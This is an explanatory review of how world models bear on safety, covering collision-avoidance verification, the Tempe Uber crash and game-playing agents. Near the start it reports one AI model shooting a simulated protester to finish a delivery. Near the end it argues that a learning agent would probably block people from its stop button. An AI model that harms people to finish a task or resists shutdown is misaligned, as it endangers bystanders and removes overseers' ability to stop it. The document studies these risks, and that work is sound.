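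A hand-written model could do better or worse, depending on its preconditions. Suppose its action "bring an object to a person" requires only that the robot can carry the object and that the person is in the room. If told to bring the toddler the knife, the planner will do so in all 100 runs. If the model also requires that only adults receive sharp objects, the planner will never do so, as long as the robot recognises both the knife and the toddler. The qualification problem is then a safety problem, because whoever writes the model has to think of every dangerous object, including medicines, hot drinks and plastic bags.

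Leaving out an effect can also protect people. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave AI models control of a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance, then continued the delivery. A planner might well do the same if its world model included shooting as a way to clear the entrance and its reward counted only parcels. Without that effect in its world model, it couldn't choose to shoot for that reason. But Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone, even though nobody had removed the gun's effects from a world model for them.

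None of these comparisons measures injuries or damage for a symbolic planner and a learned policy on the same tasks. Shakey and Remote Agent did little harm, but Shakey moved slowly among wooden blocks and Remote Agent operated far from people. Because accidents are rare, researchers would need records covering a very large number of hours to learn whether hand-written models make robots safer around people. The best such records come from road vehicles and aircraft.

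## What do automated driving and aircraft collision avoidance show?

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The established system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. Its intended successor, ACAS X, plans in a hand-written world model. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, who worked on the design at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe it in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012).

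TCAS relies on a model too, and a gap in it contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS issued one crew an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The rules assumed that pilots would comply and didn't allow TCAS to reverse the second crew's advisory, so both aircraft descended and collided.

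### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X models an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) lists the state variables in the version it examines and the number of values that version's table stores for each.

| State variable | Stored values |
|---|---|
| Horizontal distance between the aircraft | 101 |
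| Relative horizontal speed | 187 |
| Direction of the relative horizontal motion | 37 |
| Difference in altitude | 45 |
| Own vertical speed | 25 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | 25 |
| Current advisory, and whether the pilot seems to be following it | 33 |

The actions are 16 vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", and giving no advisory. The transition function gives probabilities for how the aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory.

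A near midair collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty. Each advisory carries a small one, with further penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb or descent. The ratio between these penalties determines how readily the system interrupts the pilots. For example, if the penalty were 10,000 for a near collision and 1 for an advisory, an advisory would be worthwhile whenever it reduced the chance of a near collision by more than 1 in 10,000.

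Dynamic programming produces a table with the score of every action in every stored state. In 2012, computing the table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system estimates the state from its sensors once a second, looks up the scores and picks the best action. The model leaves out the ground and any coordination with other equipped aircraft, so the system adjusts the scores for both in flight.

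Kochenderfer and colleagues show how strongly one assumption can affect the system's advice. In a simplified model, pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. The best action in the last five seconds before a collision is then to issue no advisory, because the model penalizes advisories and treats any given that late as useless. A real pilot might react in three seconds and survive. Leaving out faster responses removes the system's reason to warn the pilot, just as the stop-button agent's planning world removes its reason to protect the button. The full model avoids this by assigning probabilities to a wide range of response times.

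In simulations, ACAS X cut the probability of a near midair collision to 4.8% of what it would have been with no system, while TCAS cut it to 9.0%. Kochenderfer and colleagues put the reduction in risk relative to TCAS at 47%. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer advisories than TCAS overall, and 78% fewer when the aircraft were meant to pass 1,000 feet apart vertically. False alarms matter for safety because pilots who get too many may stop trusting the system. Some operators were already turning off TCAS's manoeuvre advisories when landing on parallel runways.

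ACAS X did worse than TCAS on those parallel approaches, where it issued 2,783 more advisories, an increase of more than a third. The designers hadn't modelled these approaches explicitly, because they carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. Leaving them out made the system alert too often, which is safer than alerting too rarely unless someone switches the system off in response.

### Checking the table against a proof

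People can read the ACAS X model but not the table that the computer derives from it. Jeannin and colleagues therefore checked the table against a separate, simpler model in which they could prove which advisories are safe.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude and closing at 800 feet per second. The system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. If the pilot responds at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravitational acceleration, the aircraft reaches this rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. It must gain those 100 feet before the other aircraft is within 500 feet horizontally, so the advisory is safe if the two start more than about 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, they must start more than about 8,900 feet apart.

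Jeannin and colleagues derived formulas that define such a *safe region* for each advisory, covering all positions and speeds. They used a theorem-proving program to show that a pilot who follows an advisory from inside its safe region will never have a near midair collision. The proof assumes that the system knows all positions and speeds exactly, that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, and that the pilot responds within set limits. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the proof took people hundreds of hours, and presents a method that derives the formulas automatically.

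Because the formulas reduce safety to simple arithmetic, a computer could check all 648.6 billion combinations of stored values. Assuming pilots take three seconds to respond, the table gave an advisory outside its safe region in 15.2 billion cases (2.3%) even though a provably safe advisory was available. The other 97.7% include situations that no advisory could be proved to resolve, so they are not all safe.

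In one conflict, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If both continue, they will pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys it levels off in the path of the descending aircraft, and the two pass only 67 feet apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

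Many of the conflicts were less serious than this one. The proof assumed that the pilot would follow a single advisory indefinitely, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second. When the team extended the proof to allow a second advisory, the number of conflicts fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how the team assumed the pilot would respond. The developers used the conflicts as stress tests for the full system. The check covered only the stored points, but the system interpolates between them in flight.

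The assumption that the other aircraft flies straight is also often false. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) replaced this assumption with a game in which both pilots can manoeuvre. They proved that, from certain starting conditions, one pilot can avoid a collision whatever the other does within set limits. Some limit is necessary because no pilot can be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft. The proof shows that a safe manoeuvre exists, but not that the ACAS X table will recommend it.

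### A safe following distance for cars

Cars routinely pass within a few feet of each other, so no car can be guaranteed safe against everything other drivers might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, therefore aims only to ensure that a car will not cause a crash. It checks this with hand-written formulas and works with any planner, learned or hand-written.

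Its best-known formula gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

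Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. If the engineers assume the rear car will also brake at 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance falls to about 13 metres. Much of the safety margin therefore depends on constants that people have to choose, and larger margins make the car slower and easier to cut in front of.

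The guarantee rests on several assumptions about other road users:

- The driver in front never brakes harder than B.
- Drivers alongside don't swerve faster than a set limit, and they correct a sideways drift within a set time.
- Oncoming drivers also brake once the two cars are dangerously close.
- People and vehicles that emerge from behind an obstacle don't exceed a set speed.

Nobody crashes if everyone follows the rules. An RSS car may still crash when someone else breaks them, but under the rules it won't be to blame. For example, if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the last term of the formula becomes zero and the rear car needs a gap of 54 metres. With a gap of 29 metres, it may hit the wreck at 57 km/h. The formulas also assume that the sensors identify and locate objects correctly.

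### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

The software assigned each detected object to a class and predicted its path from its past positions and the usual goal of that class. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It treated objects in the class "other" as stationary. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from the pedestrian's movement that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, because it stopped using an object's past positions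 whenever the object's class changed.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
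| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the woman until the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her past positions, which showed that she was crossing the road. It then predicted that she would travel along the road, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. The NTSB found that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. Discarding past positions made this omission in the model worse.

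The people who ran Uber's tests in Tempe knew about jaywalkers, but the model didn't include them as a case. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, their operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers, and Uber trained the operators to watch for them. The qualification problem is usually about conditions that nobody has thought of, but here the testers knew about the condition and left it to the operator.

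Because of the model's errors, the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, more than four seconds after the sensors first detected the woman. At first detection, the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph, and braking at about 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. Even 2.5 seconds before impact, the software could have stopped the car within its own braking limits.

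The braking design then made the outcome worse. To avoid reacting to false alarms, the software suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash completely. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and it had slowed to that speed only because it was approaching a planned turn.

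Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At the recorded speed, braking at that limit starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

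The car also had a human operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was streaming a video on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, and noted that people tend to stop paying attention when monitoring automation that usually works.

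Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-track test the system also avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed. A simple independent safety layer might therefore have made up for the planner's faulty model.

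Because the rules were explicit, investigators could trace the wrong predictions to particular design choices after the crash, and Uber could change them. It added jaywalking as a possible goal, kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and ended the braking delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation tested all the changes together, along with better classification, so it doesn't show how much the jaywalking goal contributed.

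### Keeping a vehicle where its model holds

Engineers can make a model more reliable by restricting where the vehicle uses it. An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself, including the roads, speeds, area and weather. Uber's software would start only on routes the company had already mapped in detail. Uber also limited its Tempe tests to 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow, but the operators had to enforce the weather limits themselves.

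The Tempe crash happened inside this domain, on a dry road with street lighting. Mapping a route records its kerbs, signs and buildings but doesn't restrict what people do there, so a domain could only exclude jaywalkers by leaving out almost every city street.

A narrower domain can still make errors less harmful. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 44 mph and about 9 metres from 25 mph. At the lower speed, the planner can be wrong for longer before a crash becomes unavoidable.

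Conditions can also change during a journey, so a vehicle needs run-time monitoring to detect when it has left its domain. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the examples of worsening visibility, less reliable sensors and road conditions outside the expected limits.

Restricting a system to conditions that suit it can leave people unprotected in other conditions. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Washington. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, but altitude limits prevented it from telling the pilots how to manoeuvre. These limits exist because an order to descend is dangerous near the ground and crowded airspace near an airport would set off many false alarms. But they also prevent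 the system from giving pilots instructions where aircraft fly close together.

A better model may make it possible to relax such limits. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* describes versions of the system for airliners (Xa), helicopters (Xr) and unmanned aircraft. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says investigators thought Xa and Xr could have significantly reduced the risk of the Washington collision. The NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) concludes that ACAS Xa could issue manoeuvre advisories at lower altitudes than TCAS does. When proposed legislation called only for a study of whether this was feasible, the NTSB objected that the legislation did not fully implement the agency's recommendations.

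### The balance between rules and learned driving

Automated driving has moved towards learned systems since the Tempe crash. Tesla said in 2024 that neural networks had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in its driver-assistance software. Waymo, which carries passengers without a driver, also relies heavily on learned models but checks the planned path separately before the car follows it. Explicit rules remain important for such checks and for deciding where a vehicle may drive.

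Waymo has the best safety record. In a 2025 study, its researchers compared the crash rates of its cars over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so this distance is too short to compare deaths alone usefully. The study measured the whole service, including its restricted operating area, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from learned driving and how much from explicit limits.

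Learned driving systems can still break rules that are easy to write down. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing warning lights. An engineer could write "stop for a school bus with flashing lights" in one line, and a checker could reject any path that passed the bus. The checker would still depend on the perception system to recognise the bus and its lights, as Uber's rules depended on recognising a pedestrian.

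Aviation researchers are also experimenting with learned components, and have compressed two gigabytes of ACAS X tables into a neural network of about five megabytes. The network is no easier to read than the tables, but the proved safe regions still apply to it because they don't depend on how a system computes its advisories. A hand-written model of an encounter can therefore remain useful as a check after a learned system has taken over the planning, provided that pilots and aircraft still behave as the proof assumes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X proof to show how engineers can rewrite part of a verified model without proving everything again.

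## What does structured Bayesian reinforcement learning show?

People wrote the rules in the encounter model behind ACAS X and in Uber's path predictions. An agent can also start with a partly fixed structure and learn the rest from its own experience. Researchers have mostly tested such agents in video games, where mistakes do little harm and the rules are easy to change.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Ross and Pineau (2012) describe the Bayesian version in *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains*. The agent plans with a probability distribution over world models and updates it by Bayes's rule, as the delivery robot did at the doorway. That robot considered only one pass at a time. An agent that plans further ahead can also count the value of information, the extra reward it expects later because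 of what it learns from an action now.

Suppose the robot has ten trips to make. A trip along the usual corridor succeeds with probability 0.6. A new corridor is equally likely to be always clear or always blocked. For a single trip, the usual corridor is better, at 0.6 against 0.5. If the robot uses it for all ten trips, it makes 6 deliveries on average. If the robot tries the new corridor first, it makes 10 deliveries if the corridor is clear. If the corridor is blocked, it goes back to the usual one and makes 5.4 on average. The overall average is 7.7, so trying the new corridor is worthwhile even though it is the worse choice for the first trip.

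To work this out, the agent treats its own knowledge, which can be a set of counts, as part of the state. Suppose the robot starts as if it had seen one step with a press of the stop button and one without. If it then sees 3 presses in 20 steps, it puts the chance of a press at 4 in 22, or 18%. The planner can compare futures in which the robot learns different things. But the counts can grow without limit, so exact planning soon becomes infeasible. Ross and Pineau note that most earlier methods could handle only 10 to 20 states.

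### Why structure reduces the data an agent needs

Suppose an office has ten doors, each either open or closed, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A full transition table for one action needs a probability for every pair of present and next states. The probabilities in each present state's row must add up to 1, so each row has 1,023 free numbers and the table has 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552.

A *factored* model gives each variable its own small table. If each door's next position depends on the current positions of two others, its table needs four probabilities, one for each combination of those positions. The ten doors then need only 40 numbers.

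After 1,000 steps, an agent with the full table has seen less than one transition per row on average. An agent with the factored model has about 250 observations for each probability if all the combinations are equally common, so its typical error is at most about 3 percentage points. It can also make predictions for an arrangement of doors it has never seen, as long as it has seen the relevant pairs.

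These savings depend on having the right arrows between variables, so Ross and Pineau let the agent learn the arrows too. If each of ten variables could depend on any of the ten, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible diagrams, or about 10³⁰. The agent keeps a sample of diagrams and weights each by how well it predicts. When the sample as a whole predicts poorly, the agent draws new diagrams that fit its full history better. The method performed well on simulated computer networks with thousands of states, where a crashed machine makes its neighbours more likely to crash.

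People still supply the list of variables. The agent can correct a wrong arrow between them, but if a faulty air conditioner crashes the machines and temperature isn't on the list, the agent can only look for an explanation among the machines. Learning the structure therefore helps much more with wrong predictions than with missing variables.

### From variables to objects and theories

An *object-oriented* model sorts things into classes and gives each class its own rules. If a robot learns that one fire door is too heavy to push, it can apply this to every fire door in the building. With a factored model that has a separate table for each door, the robot would have to learn about them one at a time. Class rules also carry over to a building with a different number of doors.

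*Theory-based* reinforcement learning adds assumptions that people seem to use from early childhood, for example that some objects move by themselves and some pursue goals. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduces EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent, which uses this approach.

EMPA expresses its theories in part of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which game designers use to write simple Atari-style games.

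| Part of a theory | What EMPA can express |
|---|---|
| Objects | Each class stays still, moves at random, flies like a projectile, or chases or avoids other objects. |
| Interactions | When two objects touch, one or more of 14 kinds of effect follow, such as destroying an object or picking it up. An effect may depend on what the player is carrying. |
| Endings | The player wins or loses when the number of objects in some class reaches zero. |

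With ten classes of object, this language can express more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ theories. But none of them allows objects to affect each other at a distance, and every contact has the same effect under the same conditions. For example, EMPA could not learn that a noise wakes a guard across the room, however often this happened.

### How EMPA explores and plans

EMPA starts with every theory equally probable. A theory then loses probability if it fails to explain a collision or predicts an effect that doesn't occur. Because EMPA assumes that effects are fixed, a single contact between two classes gives strong evidence about how they interact. If a later contact contradicts the rule, EMPA adds a condition, such as requiring the player to be holding a key.

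This makes exploration simple. EMPA tries to cause contact between every pair of object classes it hasn't yet seen touch, and plans a route to each contact. In a version of the game *Zelda*, it finds that it can pick up a key. The key might change how other objects behave, so EMPA tests them all again and discovers that touching the door now wins the level.

EMPA plans by simulating possible futures using only its most probable theory. It scores a simulated state higher for partial progress, such as having fewer diamonds left to collect, and for being closer to an object that matters. It also discards simulated states that contain nothing new. After each real action, it plans again if its own position or that of a nearby dangerous object differs from what it predicted. This only approximates full Bayesian planning, because EMPA doesn't average over theories when it plans and uses exploration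 goals in place of an exact value of information.

### EMPA against people and deep networks

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games and had 20 people play each one. The players saw only coloured blocks, so they couldn't guess the rules from pictures of keys or monsters. The researchers measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per step.

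Of the 90 games, EMPA was more efficient than people on roughly two-thirds, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79. DDQN, a deep network that learns from screen images without a world model, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less on 45. A newer network, Rainbow, did no better on average. In *Bait*, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to complete two levels and did not complete the other three within its limit of a million steps.

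EMPA had large advantages over the networks. The games were defined in the same language as its theories, it received a list of objects instead of an image, and it knew from the start which object it controlled and which were walls. Tsividis and colleagues therefore use the networks to estimate how much built-in knowledge helps, not as serious rivals.

The researchers also removed parts of EMPA to see which ones mattered. When random actions replaced its planned exploration, it failed on many games, at a rate similar to DDQN's. Without its rewards for partial progress or its method of discarding familiar states, it couldn't complete a single level of some games. Even with a good model, EMPA needed an efficient way to search it. None of these tests changed the language in which EMPA's theories are written, so they don't show how it performs when that language is wrong.

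### Programs that agents write from experience

VGDL restricts EMPA to fairly simple collisions, and its simulator is slow in complicated games. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with an agent called TheoryCoder. People write a few general actions, such as "move to", with preconditions and effects like those in STRIPS. A language model then uses a description of the game and up to ten random moves to write a Python program that predicts the result of each keypress.

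A classical planner puts the general actions in order, and a search through the Python program finds keypresses that carry out each one. If a prediction fails, the language model receives the predicted and actual results and revises the program. In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, TheoryCoder tried pushing a rock into some goop, which makes both disappear. The language model's first revision removed only the rock, its second removed the goop under the wrong condition, its third made an irrelevant change, and its fourth was correct.

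TheoryCoder called the language model once per game and solved every test level of *Sokoban* and *Push Boulders*, two games on which EMPA had done poorly. OpenAI's o1, which planned without a written model, solved one level of each. Because o1 is now an old model, it is more useful to compare TheoryCoder with and without its general actions. On the second *Sokoban* level, planning took 0.4 seconds with them and 150 seconds without. Ahmed and colleagues also found that a program learned in one version of *Baba Is You* could, unchanged, solve all 40 levels of another.

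WorldCoder, an earlier agent, writes one program for a whole environment, which gets harder as the environment becomes more complicated. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave WorldCoder a short demonstration of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It produced fewer than 100 lines of code, which wrongly predicted that the player could fly and fire bullets.

Their own system, PoE-World, has a language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as that touching a skull kills the player. It combines their predictions by multiplying them:

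p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Here p₁ is the probability that the first program gives to the next state, and θ₁ is that program's weight. PoE-World chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most probable. Suppose one program gives a door an 80% chance of opening and another gives it 30%. If both have a weight of 1, the combined chance is 63%. Lowering the second program's weight to 0.1 raises the combined chance to 79%. PoE-World deletes programs whose weights are very low, so it can drop a bad rule without rewriting the rest.

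In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past several hazards to collect a key worth 100 points. PoE-World collected it after a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 steps of its own. WorldCoder never did, and neither did PPO, a standard deep learning method, after 20 million steps. In *Pong*, PPO eventually won by 17 points, while PoE-World lost by about 12.

But the planner wasn't reliable. It succeeded in five of nine attempts at *Montezuma's Revenge* and four of nine at an altered version. Without learned constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes, it succeeded in two of nine attempts at each. The constraints hardly affected how accurately the model predicted the next frame, though, with 31% accuracy with them and 30% without. Accuracy one step ahead can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for long plans.

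Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, returned to a single complete program and checked its forecasts against the real game over several steps. For the actions the agent chose in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the program scored 48.7% on their prediction measure, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World, but it still failed the test about half the time.

### AXIOM

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a Bayesian agent that learns directly from pixels without a neural network. People fix the general structure of its world model, in which an image consists of objects, each object has a type that depends on its colour and shape, and each object moves according to one of several simple linear rules. Which rule applies can depend on the agent's action and on the nearest other object.

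The agent adds a new type or rule of motion when none of the existing ones explains an observation well. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge similar pieces of knowledge about interactions. For example, after losing points when a ball hits the bottom of the screen in several places, it can learn that a hit anywhere along the bottom edge loses points. It scores plans by their expected reward plus a bonus for the information they should provide.

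The researchers compared AXIOM with two deep learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten new games with 10,000 steps each. AXIOM had the highest average score on six games, tied for the highest on two and was behind on two. It used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. The table shows the average total reward on four of the games, including results for versions of AXIOM that each lack one component.

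| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |

Merging was essential in *Gold* and *Hunt* but harmful in *Cross*, so the value of this assumption depends on the environment. Additional hand-written knowledge often helped. When the researchers specified how close objects must be to interact, AXIOM's score in a driving game rose from −49 to −22, but they had to tune that distance separately for each game.

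### Do capable models still need a written world model?

EMPA and AXIOM use built-in structure to make up for their lack of general knowledge. Newer language models already have extensive knowledge of games and can write code. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether such models still benefit from maintaining an explicit world model.

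The test used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal. In the first version, the agent only had to keep a written description of the game. In the second, it also had to maintain a program that simulates the game. The third added regular prompts to simplify the program. The fourth also set a fixed format for the program and provided tools to check that the program reproduced every past observation exactly. A score of 100 means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

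| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program did not consistently help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score. The version with checks always did best, but by Rodionov's measure it used about two to three times as many resources as the text version. A better model or more reasoning often mattered more than the form of the world model.

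GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, completed all 183 levels with only a text description and took 41% fewer actions than people. The version with checks scored 98.8, and the text version scored 96.0. These results suggest that a permanent, explicit model improves performance less as agents become more capable, at least in games of this size. They don't show that code is unnecessary, because every version could write temporary programs.

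The program also didn't restrict the agent's actions. Rodionov prompted the agent to use and check its program, but the software let it take any action without doing so. Someone reading the program could therefore learn how the agent had described the game, but couldn't be sure its next action would follow from that description.

### When the environment breaks the assumed structure

Few experiments test what happens when the structure is wrong. Most tests of generalisation rearrange familiar parts. The altered *Montezuma's Revenge* has more skulls and ladders, but skulls are still fatal and the player can still climb ladders. The later levels EMPA plays also keep the rules it has already learned. Success on these levels shows that the rules transfer to new layouts, but not that the agent could perform well if its language couldn't express the rules.

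*AXIOM* includes a modest test of a broken assumption. Halfway through one game, the researchers changed the shape or colour of every object. AXIOM still recognised the objects after their shapes changed. When their colours changed, it treated them as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its score fell slightly and then recovered. The researchers could prevent this by setting AXIOM to allow for new colours and identify objects by shape. But this fix relied on their knowing exactly which assumption had failed, and the test never changed how the objects moved.

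EMPA would probably have more trouble if the rules themselves changed. Suppose a door jams at random on one push in five. EMPA's language can't describe contacts with random effects, so it would look for an explanation in what the player was carrying and might settle on a false one. Tsividis and colleagues suggest adding random effects, and say it is an open question whether EMPA's approach would work as well in environments that don't closely match its possible theories.

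TheoryCoder can rewrite its Python program but not the general actions that people gave it. In *Sokoban*, the player has to push every box into a hole, and the effects of the hand-written action for doing so include that no other box gets stuck. Without that condition, the agent could put one box into a hole while pushing another into a corner, where it would stay permanently. The planner would accept this plan even if the Python program predicted every movement correctly.

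An agent can still make good decisions when its model has the wrong structure. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) proves that under certain conditions, simple learning methods find the best policy even when their models are badly wrong. Suppose a robot can drive at slow, medium or fast speed, worth 0, 1 and 10 points, but its model requires the values to lie on a straight line. If it tries each speed equally often, its best fit is about −1.3, 3.7 and 8.7, which still ranks fast driving highest. But if the true values are 0, 10 and 8, the best fit is 2, 6 and 10, so the robot drives fast even though medium speed is better.

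Agents that can write any program may also get stuck on a wrong model, because a program can reproduce every past observation and still mispredict the next one. In one run, the version of Rodionov's agent with all the checks scored 4.8 on a game where the text version scored 90.6 with the same model and effort. In a run that a technical fault later invalidated, it took 1,008 actions on a level with a human baseline of 61.

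Rodionov describes this as tunnel vision. A later version of the agent received prompts to look for overlooked evidence after repeated failures, and its average score rose from 74.8 to 82.0. It also had faster game software, so the prompts may not account for the whole gain.

### Accidents and dangerous plans

Nearly all of these results measure how quickly an agent learns or how well it handles new levels, so they are mainly evidence about whether structured models are brittle. They provide little evidence about whether those models rule out dangerous strategies.

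Fast learning can prevent some accidents. EMPA, like people, made only a few contacts with objects that immediately lose the game, while DDQN typically made hundreds or thousands before it learned to avoid them. But even a few is too many outside a game, and EMPA learns by touching every class of object. A delivery robot built the same way would plan to bump into a technician to find out what happens. AXIOM's information bonus likewise drew it towards states where it learned something but lost points.

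Explicit structure offers a partial remedy because people can read EMPA's list of exploration goals. The robot's owner could delete "touch a technician" before the robot moves, but only if the owner spotted the problem in advance and the robot recognised technicians as a separate class.

This kind of structure does not by itself remove a reason to do harm. In one of EMPA's test games, the player can push boxes into the path of opponents to stop them from reaching a burger. The same skill would let a robot keep people away from its stop button. EMPA's theories can express obstruction, though not action at a distance. If pressing the button removed the robot from the game and so lost the game, EMPA would probably look for ways to block the button after seeing this happen once.

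To remove that incentive, people would have to cut the link between a button press and the robot's later actions, as Holtman does in the planning world. They could then compare how often agents block the button with and without the link. VGDL can describe most of what such a game would need, but none of these studies included one.

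## What do proposals for guaranteed safe AI ask of the world model?

The agents in Rodionov's tests could act without consulting the world models they had written. Guaranteed safe AI would require a world model to be consulted. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term for a family of designs in which an AI system's output takes effect only after a verifier has checked it against a safety specification within a world model.

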